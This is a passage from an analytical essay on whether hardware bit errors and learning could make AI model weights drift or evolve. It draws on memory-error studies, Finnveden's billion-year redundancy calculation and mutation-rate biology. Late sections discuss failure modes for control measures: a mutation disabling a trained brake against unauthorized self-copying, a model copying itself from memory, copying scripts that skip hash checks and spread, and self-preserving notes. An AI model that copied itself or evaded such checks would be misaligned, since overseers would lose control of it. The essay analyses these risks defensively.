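1. Multiplying error counts as if they were faults. The error rate in *DRAM Errors in the Wild* would give the terabyte model 4,800 to 13,400 mutations a day, against 0.0016 faults a day in DDR4. Error counts can even rank machines in the wrong order. Sridharan and colleagues found that the supercomputer Hopper logged four times as many memory errors as Cielo, although its fault rate was more than a third lower. The number of logged errors also depends on how often the operating system reads the log, because the hardware discards corrected errors in between. The same caution applies to newer memory. *RangeGuard* compares 35 errors per device per month in one fleet's high-bandwidth memory with 0.07 in another fleet's DDR4, but some of that 500-fold gap may come from faster memory reading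 the same bad cells more often.

2. Treating prevalence as a rate. "One processor in a thousand is defective" doesn't mean that one copy in a thousand is damaged. The working value of c happens to be close to 0.001, but only because the other inputs, 0.1 and 6, nearly cancel out. With the error rate from Mitra and colleagues, the same prevalence gives fewer than one incorrect output per million copies.

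3. Counting flips that the hardware repaired. At the 256-megabyte rate, the model collects 3,600 flips a month, and error-correcting memory would repair practically all of them. The opposite mistake is to subtract the repairs twice. Cui and colleagues note that the GPU logs they studied leave out repaired single-bit errors, so a count from those logs already excludes them.

4. Assuming that errors are independent. For memory, this makes silent errors look about 10¹⁶ times rarer than the working estimate. For processors, it spreads the damage over too many copies. In simulations by Tung and colleagues, a single fault in a GPU's control logic often corrupted 20 to 75 percent of the output from one of its processing blocks. The wrong values also tended to recur at regular intervals, such as every eighth or sixteenth position. If such a fault struck while a GPU was converting the weights to another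 format, one copy could have millions of wrong weights while the rest of the fleet had none.

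## Extending the estimate to a billion years

The figures so far cover months or years, but some claims about the future of AI cover far longer periods. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.

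The three authors argue that scriptures and other old texts leave out most of what their writers thought, so later readers have to guess how to apply them. An institution could instead store a whole AI that had learned its founders' values in detail, and consult it about each new case. The authors think that with digital error correction, the stored AI would be extremely unlikely to pick up errors "even across millions or billions of years".

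They call this part of the argument solid but are less sure that AI systems would keep their goals while learning new things. Formation Research, which looks for ways to prevent harmful lock-in, accepted the storage claim in a later post and noted that nobody had worked on it explicitly since.

### Finnveden's calculation

In the forum discussion of *AGI and Lock-In*, a commenter named Trammell asked how much extra storage it would take to keep the chance of any error in a petabyte below 1 percent for a billion years. A petabyte is 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, enough for a thousand of the terabyte models used as an example here.

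Finnveden proposed storing each bit N times and resetting all N copies to the majority value once a day. The calculation used a rate of one error per 256 megabytes per month, or 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ flips per bit per day. A billion years is 3.65 × 10¹¹ days.

With one copy, the chance that a given bit never flips is

e^(−1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ × 3.65 × 10¹¹) = e^(−5.5) ≈ 0.4 percent.

With three copies, the vote goes wrong only if two of them flip on the same day. There are three possible pairs, so the chance for each bit is

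3 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)² × 3.65 × 10¹¹ ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

That sounds tiny, but across a petabyte it comes to about 2 million wrong bits. With five copies, three must flip on the same day, and there are ten ways to choose the three:

10 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)³ × 3.65 × 10¹¹ × 8 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 10⁻⁴.

The whole petabyte therefore has a 99.99 percent chance of surviving intact.

An earthquake or accidental deletion could still destroy all five copies, so Finnveden proposed five sites with five copies each. Suppose each site has a 0.1 percent chance per day of losing its data, and the owners restore it within a day. The probability that all five sites fail together is 0.001⁵ = 10⁻¹⁵ per day, which gives a 99.96 percent chance that at least one site is always working over a billion years. This requires 25 times the original storage.

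### Checking the steps

The arithmetic is right, but the 0.4 percent is only the chance that the bit never flips. A bit that flips twice has its original value again, so the chance that an uncorrected bit is right after a billion years is just over 50 percent.

The memory rate overestimates errors in modern chips. The table repeats the calculation with the upper bound from Ask.com's servers and the DDR4 fault rate, and gives the expected number of wrong bits in a petabyte after a billion years.

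| Copies of each bit | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit-day | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 10¹⁵ (half of them) | 4 × 10¹³ | 6 × 10¹¹ |
| 3 | 2 million | 1.5 | 0.0004 |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

At the DDR4 rate, three copies seem to be enough. However, the table counts every fault as a single flipped bit, but a few faults scramble an entire chip. Beigi and colleagues put the rate of these faults at 0.4 to 0.7 FIT per chip, or roughly one chip in 100 million per day. A petabyte fills about a million 8-gigabit chips. If the three copies of each chip's data are on separate chips, two of the three would fail on the same day somewhere in the archive 100 to 300 times in a billion years. Each time, the vote would get about 2 billion bits wrong. With five copies, the expected number of such losses is below 0.00002, which supports Finnveden's choice of five for a reason the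 original calculation didn't include.

Storing five copies of every bit also takes much more space than an ordinary SEC-DED code, which adds only 12.5 percent. With daily scrubbing, a petabyte would have about a 1 percent chance of a triple flip in a billion years, even at the old rate. A hash would reveal the damage, and another site could supply the correct data. If flips are independent, five sites with SEC-DED would need 5.6 times the original storage instead of 25.

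The site calculation depends heavily on fast repairs. If restoring a site took a month instead of a day, all five would be down in the same month about 300 times in a billion years. With ten sites, the expected number of total losses over that period would fall to 0.000007.

All of this assumes that somebody keeps replacing the hardware. A hard drive left alone for a billion years would lose its magnetism, and Finnveden noted that error correction can't help with that. Gács (1986) wrote more generally that stored information decays and "must be actively maintained".

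### The vote needs protection too

If a single processor compares the five copies and writes the majority value back to all of them, a defect in that processor can put the same wrong value in all five, and the next day's vote will keep it. At the working rate of 6 × 10⁻⁴ wrong values per terabyte, a daily pass over a petabyte would write 0.6 wrong values a day, or about 220 billion in a billion years. Even the lowest estimate for defective cores gives 220 million.

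The remedy is to use five processors, each of which reads all five copies but writes only to its own. A wrong vote then damages one copy, and the next vote repairs it. Finnveden expected voting errors to be negligible if engineers avoided too many correlations between them. That condition matters more than the memory error rate, since ignoring it raises the expected number of errors from 0.0001 to billions.

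A computer that runs an AI has to protect its calculations as well as its files. In his lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, von Neumann (1952) asked how reliable a machine can be if each of its parts fails with some fixed probability. It seems that the machine can't be more reliable than its last part, because that part produces the answer.

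He avoided the limit by never relying on a single part for the answer. Each signal travels on a bundle of wires. The bundle counts as a yes if at least 93 percent of its wires are on and as a no if at most 7 percent are on. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. The machine carries out each step many times in parallel, then reduces the errors in the bundle before the next step.

One way to clean up is to take wires three at a time and output the majority. If a fraction α of the wires is wrong, the fraction afterwards is

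3α² − 2α³.

If 10 percent of the wires are wrong at the start, 2.8 percent are wrong after one round of cleaning and 0.23 percent after two. The parts that do the cleaning also make mistakes, so the share of wrong wires settles at a low level above zero. The wires must also be shuffled between rounds, because otherwise wrong ones can stay together and outvote the right ones.

Von Neumann considered a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes that each failed once in 200 operations. Limiting it to one error every eight hours would have required bundles of 14,000 wires and about 42,000 times as many parts. He called the technique impractical for the technology of the time. But making the bundles 25 percent larger would make the machine about 1,600 times more reliable.

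No bundle size was enough in this design if the failure rate per part was above about 1.07 percent. Later designs tolerate more. *Tight Limits on Nonlocality from Nontrivial Communication Complexity* (2018) gives a limit of about 8.9 percent for one class of circuits with two-input gates. Modern processors have error rates far below these limits. Even the pessimistic estimate of one silent error per processor every 19 days is about one error in 5 × 10¹⁵ clock ticks, so modern processors need far less redundancy than vacuum tubes.

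The redundancy required also grows slowly with the length of the calculation. According to *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023), the number of gates must increase by a factor proportional to log(G/δ), where G is the size of the original circuit and δ is the acceptable chance of a wrong result. Suppose an AI does 10²⁰ operations a year and δ is 1 percent. G/δ is then 10²² for one year and 10³¹ for a billion years. The logarithm rises from 22 to 31, so a billion times as much work needs only about 40 percent more redundancy.

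### A cause that reaches every copy

These calculations multiply small probabilities, which is valid only if the failures are independent. Von Neumann called it unrealistic to assume a constant failure rate that doesn't depend on a part's history or surroundings. Engineers use the term common-cause failure for a single event that defeats several supposedly independent safeguards.

Let p be the daily chance of an event that corrupts the same data in every copy. For a 99 percent chance of surviving a billion years,

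e^(−p × 3.65 × 10¹¹) ≥ 0.99, so p ≤ 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ (approximately).

That is one event in about 100 billion years, seven times the age of the universe. Adding identical copies does not help, because p stays the same. Going from five copies to seven would only reduce the expected number of independent errors, from 10⁻⁴ to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

No field study can measure such a rate, so the case for a billion years has to rest on how the system is designed. To show with 95 percent confidence that p is low enough, engineers would have to watch a million archives for 300,000 years without a common-cause failure. Alibaba's study of processors, one of the largest, covered about 2.7 million processor-years. Testing a claim about a thousand years would take only about 300,000 archive-years, or three years with 100,000 archives.

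Shared software is an obvious possible common cause, as the firmware bug in CERN's disks showed. Some bugs depend on the date. For example, a 64-bit nanosecond counter overflows after 585 years, and if all five sites started counting from the same date, their counters would all overflow at the same moment.

A design defect in the chips could also corrupt several copies in the same way. Core 59 at Facebook returned a wrong answer only for certain inputs. The five copies in an archive contain the same data, so five processors with the same defect would receive the same inputs and could make the same mistake. Even unrelated defects would occasionally coincide. If the owners replaced the processors every five years and one in a thousand was defective, three of the five voting on a given piece of data would be defective at once in about two of the 200 million generations of hardware. Those three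 would still have to make the same mistake on the same day, which is unlikely unless they shared a design.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that errors are not independent when a large event causes them, such as a meteor hitting a computer. But they argue that such events are rare and usually noticeable, because they either cause a visible accident or make the system malfunction at once. An institution with copies in many distant places could then replace the damaged ones. They also suggest repeating each part of a calculation on different pieces of hardware.

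Distance between sites protects well against meteors and earthquakes, but a faulty software update can reach every site in minutes. Different pieces of hardware may also share the same design. And hardware failures can be hard to notice, as with the uncontained GPU errors at Delta and the missing files at Facebook.

Varied designs are a stronger defense. Suppose three teams build separate archives with different chips and software. Each archive loses all its data to a common-cause failure once in a thousand years, and its owners restore it from another archive within a week. The chance that all three fail in the same week at some point in a billion years is about 0.04 percent. Engineers could plausibly test for a failure rate of once in a thousand years, but not once in 100 billion years.

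This calculation still assumes that the three designs fail independently. Teams that work from the same specification can misunderstand it in the same way, and an intruder could attack all three. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about outside threats, since a hack might cause worldwide problems if power were very centralized. The calculation therefore supports a narrower claim than theirs, that random hardware errors need not damage the data in a billion years. Nobody can yet reliably estimate the chance that something else will damage it.

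### Kowald's error catastrophe

A biologist's explanation for the absence of alien spacecraft suggests the opposite. A probe that could mine asteroids and build copies of itself could spread across the galaxy in a few million years, yet none seem to be here. In *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, Kowald (2016) proposed that such probes always break down after a limited number of generations because each one builds the next slightly worse.

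The idea comes from cell biology. Ribosomes, the structures that make a cell's proteins, are partly made of proteins, so inaccurate ribosomes make even less accurate ones. Below a critical level of accuracy, the errors grow until the cell can't make working proteins, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Above that level, where living cells normally operate, the error rate stabilizes and the cell line can continue indefinitely.

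Kowald's model gives a probe's working condition after n generations as

S(n) = qⁿ,

where q is the share of function that survives each round of copying. The time needed to build the next probe is

T(n) = k ÷ (S(n) − S_d),

where k sets the overall speed and S_d is the condition at which building stops altogether. In the example, q is 0.95, S_d is 0.1, and the first copy takes 500 years. The probes stop reproducing after 45 generations. With stars five light-years apart, they never get beyond 225 light-years from home. They cover the first 100 light-years in 29,000 years, but the next 100 take another 114,000.

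In the model, any q below 1 eventually brings S down to the limit, so breakdown is inevitable. Kowald concedes that engineers could build a probe that avoids breakdown, just as cells do, but he argues that they never would. Living beings have limited lifespans, so they prefer results they might live to see. They also have limited resources, so they won't spend them on precision they don't need. He concludes that they will choose a cheaper, faster probe that works for long enough and eventually fails.

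This is doubtful even for physical probes. Kowald sketches how building time might depend on accuracy, but has no data showing that the fastest design falls below the critical level. The argument also has to hold for every civilization that builds probes, since one unusually patient civilization could fill the galaxy.

Copying errors compound much less in digital data than in machine parts. A part that comes out slightly too large can make the next part larger still. A computer reads a slightly weak 1 as a 1 and writes a full-strength 1 into the next copy. Over 45 rounds of monthly copying with checked transfers, the terabyte model would collect about 0.03 wrong values among its trillion weights. Kowald's probes lose 90 percent of their function in the same number of generations.

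The economic premise hardly applies either. Better machine tools cost money and take time to build, but a SHA-256 hash takes only 32 bytes. An institution that wants to preserve its values for a billion years also lacks the motive Kowald gives for cutting corners. The decay he describes happens "without a single bit being changed", so it doesn't take place in the computers.

*The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) similarly argues against the fear that probes would mutate and multiply out of control. A simple checksum might be enough to stop any mutant from starting up. Filling the galaxy would take about 100 billion replications. If one copy of the software in 10,000 came out damaged, as in the estimate for defective cores, there would be 10 million damaged copies. CRC-32 would have a 0.2 percent chance of missing even one of them.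 But if the probes skipped the check one time in a million, about ten damaged copies would start up.

Kowald's argument does apply to the hardware. Finnveden's archive needs new drives and processors for a billion years, and the factories that make them need machines from other factories. If each generation of factories were slightly worse than the last, errors would eventually become too frequent for any code to correct. *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (Centauri Dreams, 2026) suggests that the real obstacles for probes are aging materials and the difficulty of making every tool needed to make other tools. A civilization on a planet has an easier task than a lone probe, because it can measure new parts against fixed standards and replace a bad factory with help from good ones. Life on Earth has also kept copying its own machinery for over 3 billion years.

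### Would anyone pay for it?

With 25 copies of everything, 96 percent of the storage is redundant. Trammell asked in the same discussion whether this would put a civilization at a disadvantage against rivals that devoted fewer resources to stability. Finnveden answered that protecting every bit this way would be a big handicap, but protecting a few crucial files, such as the minds of a few decision-makers, would require little extra storage.

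A company running a million copies of the example model uses an exabyte of memory for their weights. Storing the master 25 times takes 25 terabytes, or 0.0025 percent as much. The running copies don't need this protection if the company regularly reloads them from the master. Repeating every calculation three or five times would take far more computing power, so the total resources needed depend on how much of the AI's work has to be free of errors.

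Finnveden also suggested that stability might help a civilization compete. Random errors might act like cancer in an animal, or split a society into factions that a united enemy could conquer. Even a civilization that didn't care about preserving its values would then want to prevent errors.

Trammell also asked whether even a world government without rivals might accept some risk of changed values in return for ten times the usable storage. Finnveden thought this unlikely. A government whose goals were easy to satisfy would have resources to spare for safety. One that always wanted more would care most about the distant future, when it could use the resources of space, so it would also want its values to last. The exceptions were governments that cared less about the future just because it was far away, or that didn't much mind the most likely changes to their values.

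Another commenter, Wei Dai, objected to considering whether lock-in is feasible separately from how much value it would sacrifice. If the only way to achieve lock-in sacrificed 99 percent of the universe's potential value, that would be more important to know than that it was possible. Wei Dai worried mainly that blocking bad arguments could sacrifice an enormous amount of value, since an institution might have to stop philosophy altogether. Redundant storage would sacrifice little by comparison.

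Formation Research looks for ways to make a harmful lock-in less stable. One of its proposals is to add random noise to an AI's weights while it runs, although this would probably make the AI worse at everything else too. The noise would also have to be added to the master copy, or the next reload would remove it.

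## Judging whether the remaining errors could feed natural selection

In a chain of monthly copies of the terabyte model, made with checked transfers, each copy gains an average of 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ inherited changes. Biologists have measured the same kind of rate in viruses, bacteria and people, all of which evolve. Comparing the rates helps show whether so few errors could feed natural selection, but the answer also depends on how many copies there are and what happens to the changed ones.

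### Mutation rates in living things

DNA is built from paired chemical units called bases. When the bacterium *Escherichia coli* copies its DNA, it gets about one base pair in two billion wrong. BioNumbers, a database of biological measurements, lists the rate as 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ mutations per base pair per replication. The bacterium's genome has about 4.6 million base pairs, so each copy has about 0.0025 mutations on average, or one mutation in every 400 copies.

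Other microbes have nearly the same mutation rate per genome. *A constant rate of spontaneous mutation in DNA-based microbes* (Drake, 1991) compared a bacterium, a yeast, a mold and viruses that infect bacteria. Their genome sizes differed by a factor of about 6,500 and their rates per base pair by about 16,000, but their rates per genome differed by a factor of only 2.5. The average was 0.0033 mutations per genome copy, or about one mutation in every 300 copies.

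RNA viruses mutate much more often. *Rates of spontaneous mutation* (1998) gives about one mutation per genome per replication for those that burst the cells they infect, and about 0.1 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Humans have even more mutations per generation, partly because many cell divisions separate a parent's conception from a child's. *Human de novo mutation rates from a four-generation pedigree reference* (Porubsky, Dashnow and colleagues, 2025) estimates 98 to 206 new mutations per child, based on DNA from a 28-member family.

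| Genome | Number of sites | Changes per site | Changes per genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA viruses that burst cells | 10⁴ bases | 10⁻⁴ | about 1 |
| *E. coli* | 4.6 × 10⁶ base pairs | 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0025 |
| Humans, per generation | 6 × 10⁹ base pairs | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ (single letters only) | 98–206 (all types) |
| Example model, checked transfers | 8 × 10¹² bits | 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Example model, nothing checked | 8 × 10¹² bits | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.04 |

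The model's working rate is closest to that of *Salmonella*. *Rates of Mutations and Transcript Errors in the Foodborne Pathogen Salmonella enterica* reports about 0.0005 mutations per genome per generation, among the lowest rates known for bacteria.

This match is a coincidence, because evolution shaped the bacterial rate but not the model's. In *Avoiding Dangerous Missense*, Drake (2009) describes an old proposal that organisms balance the harm from mutations against the resources needed to copy more accurately. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type in an animal* describes another explanation, called the drift barrier. In a small population, luck affects survival more than a tiny improvement in accuracy does, so selection can't favor the improvement. This doesn't seem to explain yeast's mutation rate, which is over 3,000 times the estimated barrier, according to *The rate and molecular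 spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast*. The model's rate instead depends on its hardware and its operator, who could reduce it to zero by loading every copy from the master.

The human family also provides a biological example of k, the fraction of changes that pass to the next copy. About 16 percent of the children's new single-letter mutations arose after fertilization, in the early embryo, whose cells can form both the body and the germ line. Porubsky and colleagues found 62 of these mutations in four people whose children they had also sequenced, and 40 of the 62 reached the next generation, so k is about 0.65.

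### Why a bit is not a base

The model looks almost 7 million times more accurate than *E. coli* per site, but it is only about four times more accurate per genome. The per-genome comparison is fairer for judging whether a lineage stays intact, because each copy inherits the whole file and a longer file has more places for errors. Drake also considered the mutation rate of the entire genome, or at least of the part that matters, the most important one for evolution.

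That qualification makes a large difference for humans. *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, Ellery and Eiben's plan for controlling self-replicating machines on the Moon, puts the active share of human DNA at only 3 percent. If biologists count only the DNA where mutations matter and measure per cell division, the mutation rate in humans and other complex organisms is again close to one in 300.

A model's file has no obvious equivalent of inactive DNA, but many of its bits, such as the lowest bit of each weight, matter very little. Similarly, three letters of DNA usually specify one building block of a protein, and changing the third letter often doesn't change the protein. DNA can also gain or lose a letter, which shifts how the cell reads the rest of the gene, whereas a flipped bit doesn't shift the bits around it.

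A base can hold two bits of information, but these differences mean that no fixed ratio relates flipped bits to mutated bases. The per-genome comparison is therefore accurate only to about an order of magnitude. If only a tenth of the model's bits had any noticeable effect, the rate of noticeable changes would fall to 6.5 × 10⁻⁵.

### The error threshold

If copying is too inaccurate, even the best version in a population can disappear because it produces damaged copies faster than good ones. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out in the 1970s how inaccurate copying can be before this happens.

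Suppose the original makes 1 + s copies in the time that each of its mutants makes one. If errors strike independently and each copy has U of them on average, the fraction of perfect copies is e^(−U). Each round therefore multiplies the number of originals by (1 + s) × e^(−U), while the mutants at least replace themselves. Ignoring the rare mutation that restores the original, it persists only if

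**(1 + s) × e^(−U) > 1, or U < ln(1 + s).**

If the original copies itself 1 percent faster than its mutants, it can tolerate about 0.01 changes per copy. The usual rule of thumb for microbes, at most about one error per genome, corresponds to an original that copies itself 2.7 times as fast.

RNA viruses are close to that limit. BioNumbers' *Mutation rates in Lytic RNA viruses* reports that raising their mutation rate about 2.5-fold wipes out the population. DNA microbes, at 0.0033, are far below the limit.

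The example model is also below the error threshold, as long as damaged copies do slightly worse than the original. Defective cores tend to write several wrong values at once, so only about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ of the copies in a checked chain change each month, even though the average number of changes per copy is 6.5 × 10⁻⁴. An advantage of 0.015 percent over damaged copies would be enough to preserve the original. With an advantage of 1 percent, about 98.5 percent of the population would match the original exactly.

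But a slightly damaged model may get copied just as often as an intact one. In that case s is zero, and selection does not preserve the original. The share of intact copies would halve about every 385 years if transfers were checked, and about every 17 months if nothing were checked.

Comparing each copy with the original hash solves this problem by giving intact copies an artificial advantage. If 2 percent of the changed copies get past the check, and the operator replaces the rejected ones with good copies, an intact copy is 50 times as likely to survive each round. Then 1 + s is 50, so the threshold is ln 50, or about 3.9 changes per copy. Even the highest estimate for a chain with no checks, 1.1 changes a month, is well below that.

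A lineage can also keep its abilities after it no longer contains an exact copy of the original. At the working rate, a checked chain would have about eight wrong values among its trillion weights after a thousand years. At the highest estimate, 0.9 errors a month, it would have about 11,000, or one wrong weight in 90 million. A few of those errors could still be important.

### How many variants the errors supply

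Natural selection can start with one useful error anywhere in the population, whereas destroying a lineage takes many errors per copy. The expected number of new variants is the number of copies multiplied by the chance that each one changes. A million separate chains with checked transfers would produce about 150 changed copies a month.

Most of these changes would do nothing or cause harm. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in a million makes the model get copied 3 percent more often. The new variant starts as a single copy, so it will usually disappear by chance before it can spread. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, uses the standard result that a beneficial mutation's chance of taking over is about twice its advantage, which is 6 percent here. The number of successful variants is then

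150 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.06 = 9 × 10⁻⁶ a month,

or one every 9,000 years. After that, the variant still has to spread. Yudkowsky gives 768 generations for a gene with a 3 percent advantage, which would be 64 years of monthly copying.

With no checks, about 40,000 copies would change each month, and a successful variant would appear every 35 years. A billion checked chains would produce one about every nine years. Both times assume that one change in a million is useful, which is a made-up figure, and nobody has measured the real one. Still, they show that a very large population or a careless operator could make up for a low error rate.

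A specific change is much less likely, and its likelihood depends more on the rate per site than on the rate per genome. A milliliter of bacterial culture can contain a billion *E. coli*, enough for any given base pair to mutate in one of them about every other generation. A million copies of the model would flip a given bit about once in a billion years. It would take almost 7 × 10¹⁵ copies to cover the model's possible changes as thoroughly as the bacteria cover theirs.

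More errors do not always mean faster evolution. Sanjuán (2012), in *From Molecular Genetics to Phylodynamics*, compared viruses' mutation rates with how fast they evolve. Harmful mutations slow evolution in Sanjuán's model, which predicts that RNA viruses would evolve less well if they mutated even more. The example AI model has so few errors that this effect would be negligible, and doubling its error rate would roughly double its supply of useful variants.

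### The case that digital copying stops evolution

Yudkowsky was answering the claim that natural selection will continue wherever competitors with limited resources can pass on their characteristics. He argued that the important question is how much selection there is, and used Price's equation to answer it:

**change in the average characteristic = covariance(relative fitness, characteristic)**

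Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together. Suppose one copy in a million has a change that makes it spread 3 percent faster. If that copy is scored 1 and the others 0, the covariance between score and relative rate of spread is about 10⁻⁶ × 0.03, so the share of changed copies rises from 1 in a million to 1.03 in a million. If every copy is identical, the covariance is zero and selection changes nothing, however strong the competition.

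Yudkowsky then discussed a proposal from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization, to keep microscopic machines identical by encrypting their building instructions. With this encryption, a single flipped bit would scramble the entire decrypted text. Each machine would also pass on the original encrypted instructions, so its offspring would not inherit mistakes made during assembly.

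An AI model normally still works after one of its weights is flipped, but with this kind of encryption the flip would scramble the file of weights and the model would produce gibberish. Ordinary disk encryption usually protects less, because a flip scrambles only the 16-byte block that contains it, which holds 16 of the example model's weights. Neither method helps if the next copy is made from the decrypted weights in memory, where the flip may have occurred.

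Hashes and backups eliminate nearly all random mutation from a master file that has an independent hash and good replicas. Some people go further and argue that they eliminate it entirely from properly stored data, so that an AI's values could drift only through bad decisions. That argument depends mostly on the data being properly stored. An operator who copies running models in an unchecked chain gets 0.04 changes per copy, despite having the same processors and access to the same hashes.

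Ellery and Eiben proposed error-correcting codes as one of several safeguards for their lunar machines. They also wanted to keep the weights of the machines' neural networks fixed, stop the machines from sending messages to each other, and control the supply of sodium and chlorine, which are scarce on the Moon. The codes could also protect a counter that limits how many generations a machine may produce.

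Ellery and Eiben considered an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per bit desirable for a population of up to a million machines, but they point out that the rate has to suit the length of the genome. If each machine carried a one-megabyte blueprint, the whole population would have about 0.008 errors per round of copying. A million copies of the terabyte model would have about 8,000 errors at the same rate.

They also conceded that their codes might only slow evolution, since errors would eventually appear if the population kept growing. More error correction can postpone those errors with few extra resources.

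Another way to prevent evolution is to make a design so brittle that every mutation breaks it. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) points out that organisms evolve in small steps, so many small changes leave them working. Engineers change designs in larger steps, and a random error in an engineered machine is unlikely to produce another machine that works.

This argument is much weaker for neural networks. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, so small changes often leave the model working, as they did in the experiments by Altenbernd and colleagues.

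### One change that removes a brake

The conditions Yudkowsky listed, such as accurate inheritance over many generations, are those evolution needs to build complicated new adaptations. A commenter on the post replied that a dangerous change could be much simpler. If engineers built microscopic machines that replicated until a separate circuit shut them off, a single mutation that disabled the circuit would let one machine's descendants multiply without limit.

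This is a serious objection, because removing something usually takes fewer changes than building it. If the disabled machines doubled every month, one would become a million in 20 months. Their advantage would also be so large that the first one would probably not disappear by chance.

The danger depends on how many different errors could disable the brake. If only an error in one particular bit could disable it, this would happen about once in a billion years across a million checked chains, compared with about once in a thousand years if an error in any of a million bits could. The number of such bits is unknown for a brake that consists of trained behavior, such as a tendency not to make unauthorized copies, because training spreads such behavior over many weights.

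Engineers can make accidental failure much less likely by requiring several independent parts to approve each copy. They can also put the brake in separate software that the model can't change, and check that software against its own hash. Loading every new copy from the master would keep accidental changes in a running copy's weights out of copies made the normal way, but it would not stop a model that had lost its brake from copying itself directly from memory.

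### Errors outside the file

A machine that copies itself could pass on faults even if its blueprint contains no errors. Freitas and Merkle quote the nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix's warning that a badly built robot arm might build other arms with the same fault. They also quote Yudkowsky's comparison with prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold without any change in DNA.

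Yudkowsky thought such faults would rarely help a machine reproduce. In his example, a machine copies itself every 1,000 seconds, and a fault cuts the time to 999.99999 seconds, an advantage of one part in 100 million. Even if chance didn't eliminate the fault, it would take about 1.4 billion generations, or 44,000 years, to spread from one in a million machines to half of them.

The same calculation shows that an advantageous variant can take longer to spread than the population lasts. This answers the common argument that evolution is inevitable because, among quadrillions of variants, at least one must have some advantage.

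A copying script that travels with the model could spread its own defect, as a prion does. If an error makes the script skip the hash check, every later copy inherits the faulty script, and errors in the weights then go unnoticed. A hash that covers only the weights would not detect the faulty script, so the operator also has to check the software that does the copying. Defective processor cores do not spread this way, because the files they damage do not build more defective cores.

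A script like this could even spread because it skips checks. *Why are RNA virus mutation rates so damn high?* (Duffy, 2018) discusses evidence that selection favors fast copying in poliovirus, and that the faster copying enzymes make more mistakes. If models copied themselves and competed for machines, those that skipped checks might copy slightly faster and raise their own mutation rate as a side effect. This is less likely with present-day models, because they don't normally carry their own copying software.

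### Variation from learning

A flipped bit is easy to detect by comparing a file with its original. Some critics of the digital-copying argument accept this but object that an autonomous AI would keep changing its own code and weights as it learned. Versions that helped keep the system running or got copied more often would become more common, even if the hardware never made a mistake. A useful change could also spread between running machines within seconds, not just from one generation to the next.

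In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman similarly concede that error correction ensures correct storage and execution but doesn't protect against unpredictable changes "that arise from correct processing of data". An AI has to learn facts and adjust its habits to do its job, and its goals may not be neatly separate from the rest of its thinking. The meaning of its concepts can also shift. For example, an AI told to protect people might later have to decide whether a digital copy of someone counts as a person.

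Learning can also produce far more variation than hardware errors:

| Source of change | Amount that can change | When |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware errors, checked chain | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ values on average | each monthly copy |
| A saved note of 100 characters | 800 bits | each note |
| A 10-megabyte memory file | up to 8 × 10⁷ bits | each rewrite |
| One gigabyte of tuned weights | up to 8 × 10⁹ bits | each round of tuning |
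| All the weights of the example model | up to 8 × 10¹² bits | each training step |

If each hardware error changes one bit, a checked chain would need about 100,000 years to change as many bits as one 100-character note. The note is also much more likely to be useful than those errors, since the model wrote it for a reason. Even if only one note in a million reached later copies, notes would still supply far more inherited variation than hardware errors.

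More variation does not automatically lead to more evolution. Yudkowsky argued that companies compete but barely evolve, because a new company doesn't closely resemble its parent. People design most of a company's complicated features, and bankruptcy only removes some of those designs. AI developers similarly design large changes and then select the models that sell or perform well, so most of the complexity comes from the developers rather than from selection.

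Learning can also erase what earlier copies learned. If each copy rewrites half of its inherited notes at random, a note has a 1 in 16 chance of lasting four generations. Selection can't build much on a trait that disappears so quickly. But a note with an instruction for later copies to preserve it might last much longer, and it would spread further if it also led to more copies of the model.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest several ways to prevent learned changes from shifting an institution's goals, including having many AIs with slightly different backgrounds decide independently and following the majority. If each of five AIs had an independent 10 percent chance of drifting to the same wrong answer, the majority would be wrong less than 1 percent of the time. The vote would not help if all five had learned from the same misleading material.

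They also suggest frequently resetting AIs to a well-tested state. This removes both hardware errors and learned changes, including useful ones. For work that needs a long memory, they would let the AI keep its context and have other AIs with less context supervise and retest it. The supervisors might not be able to judge every action, but they could block catastrophic ones.
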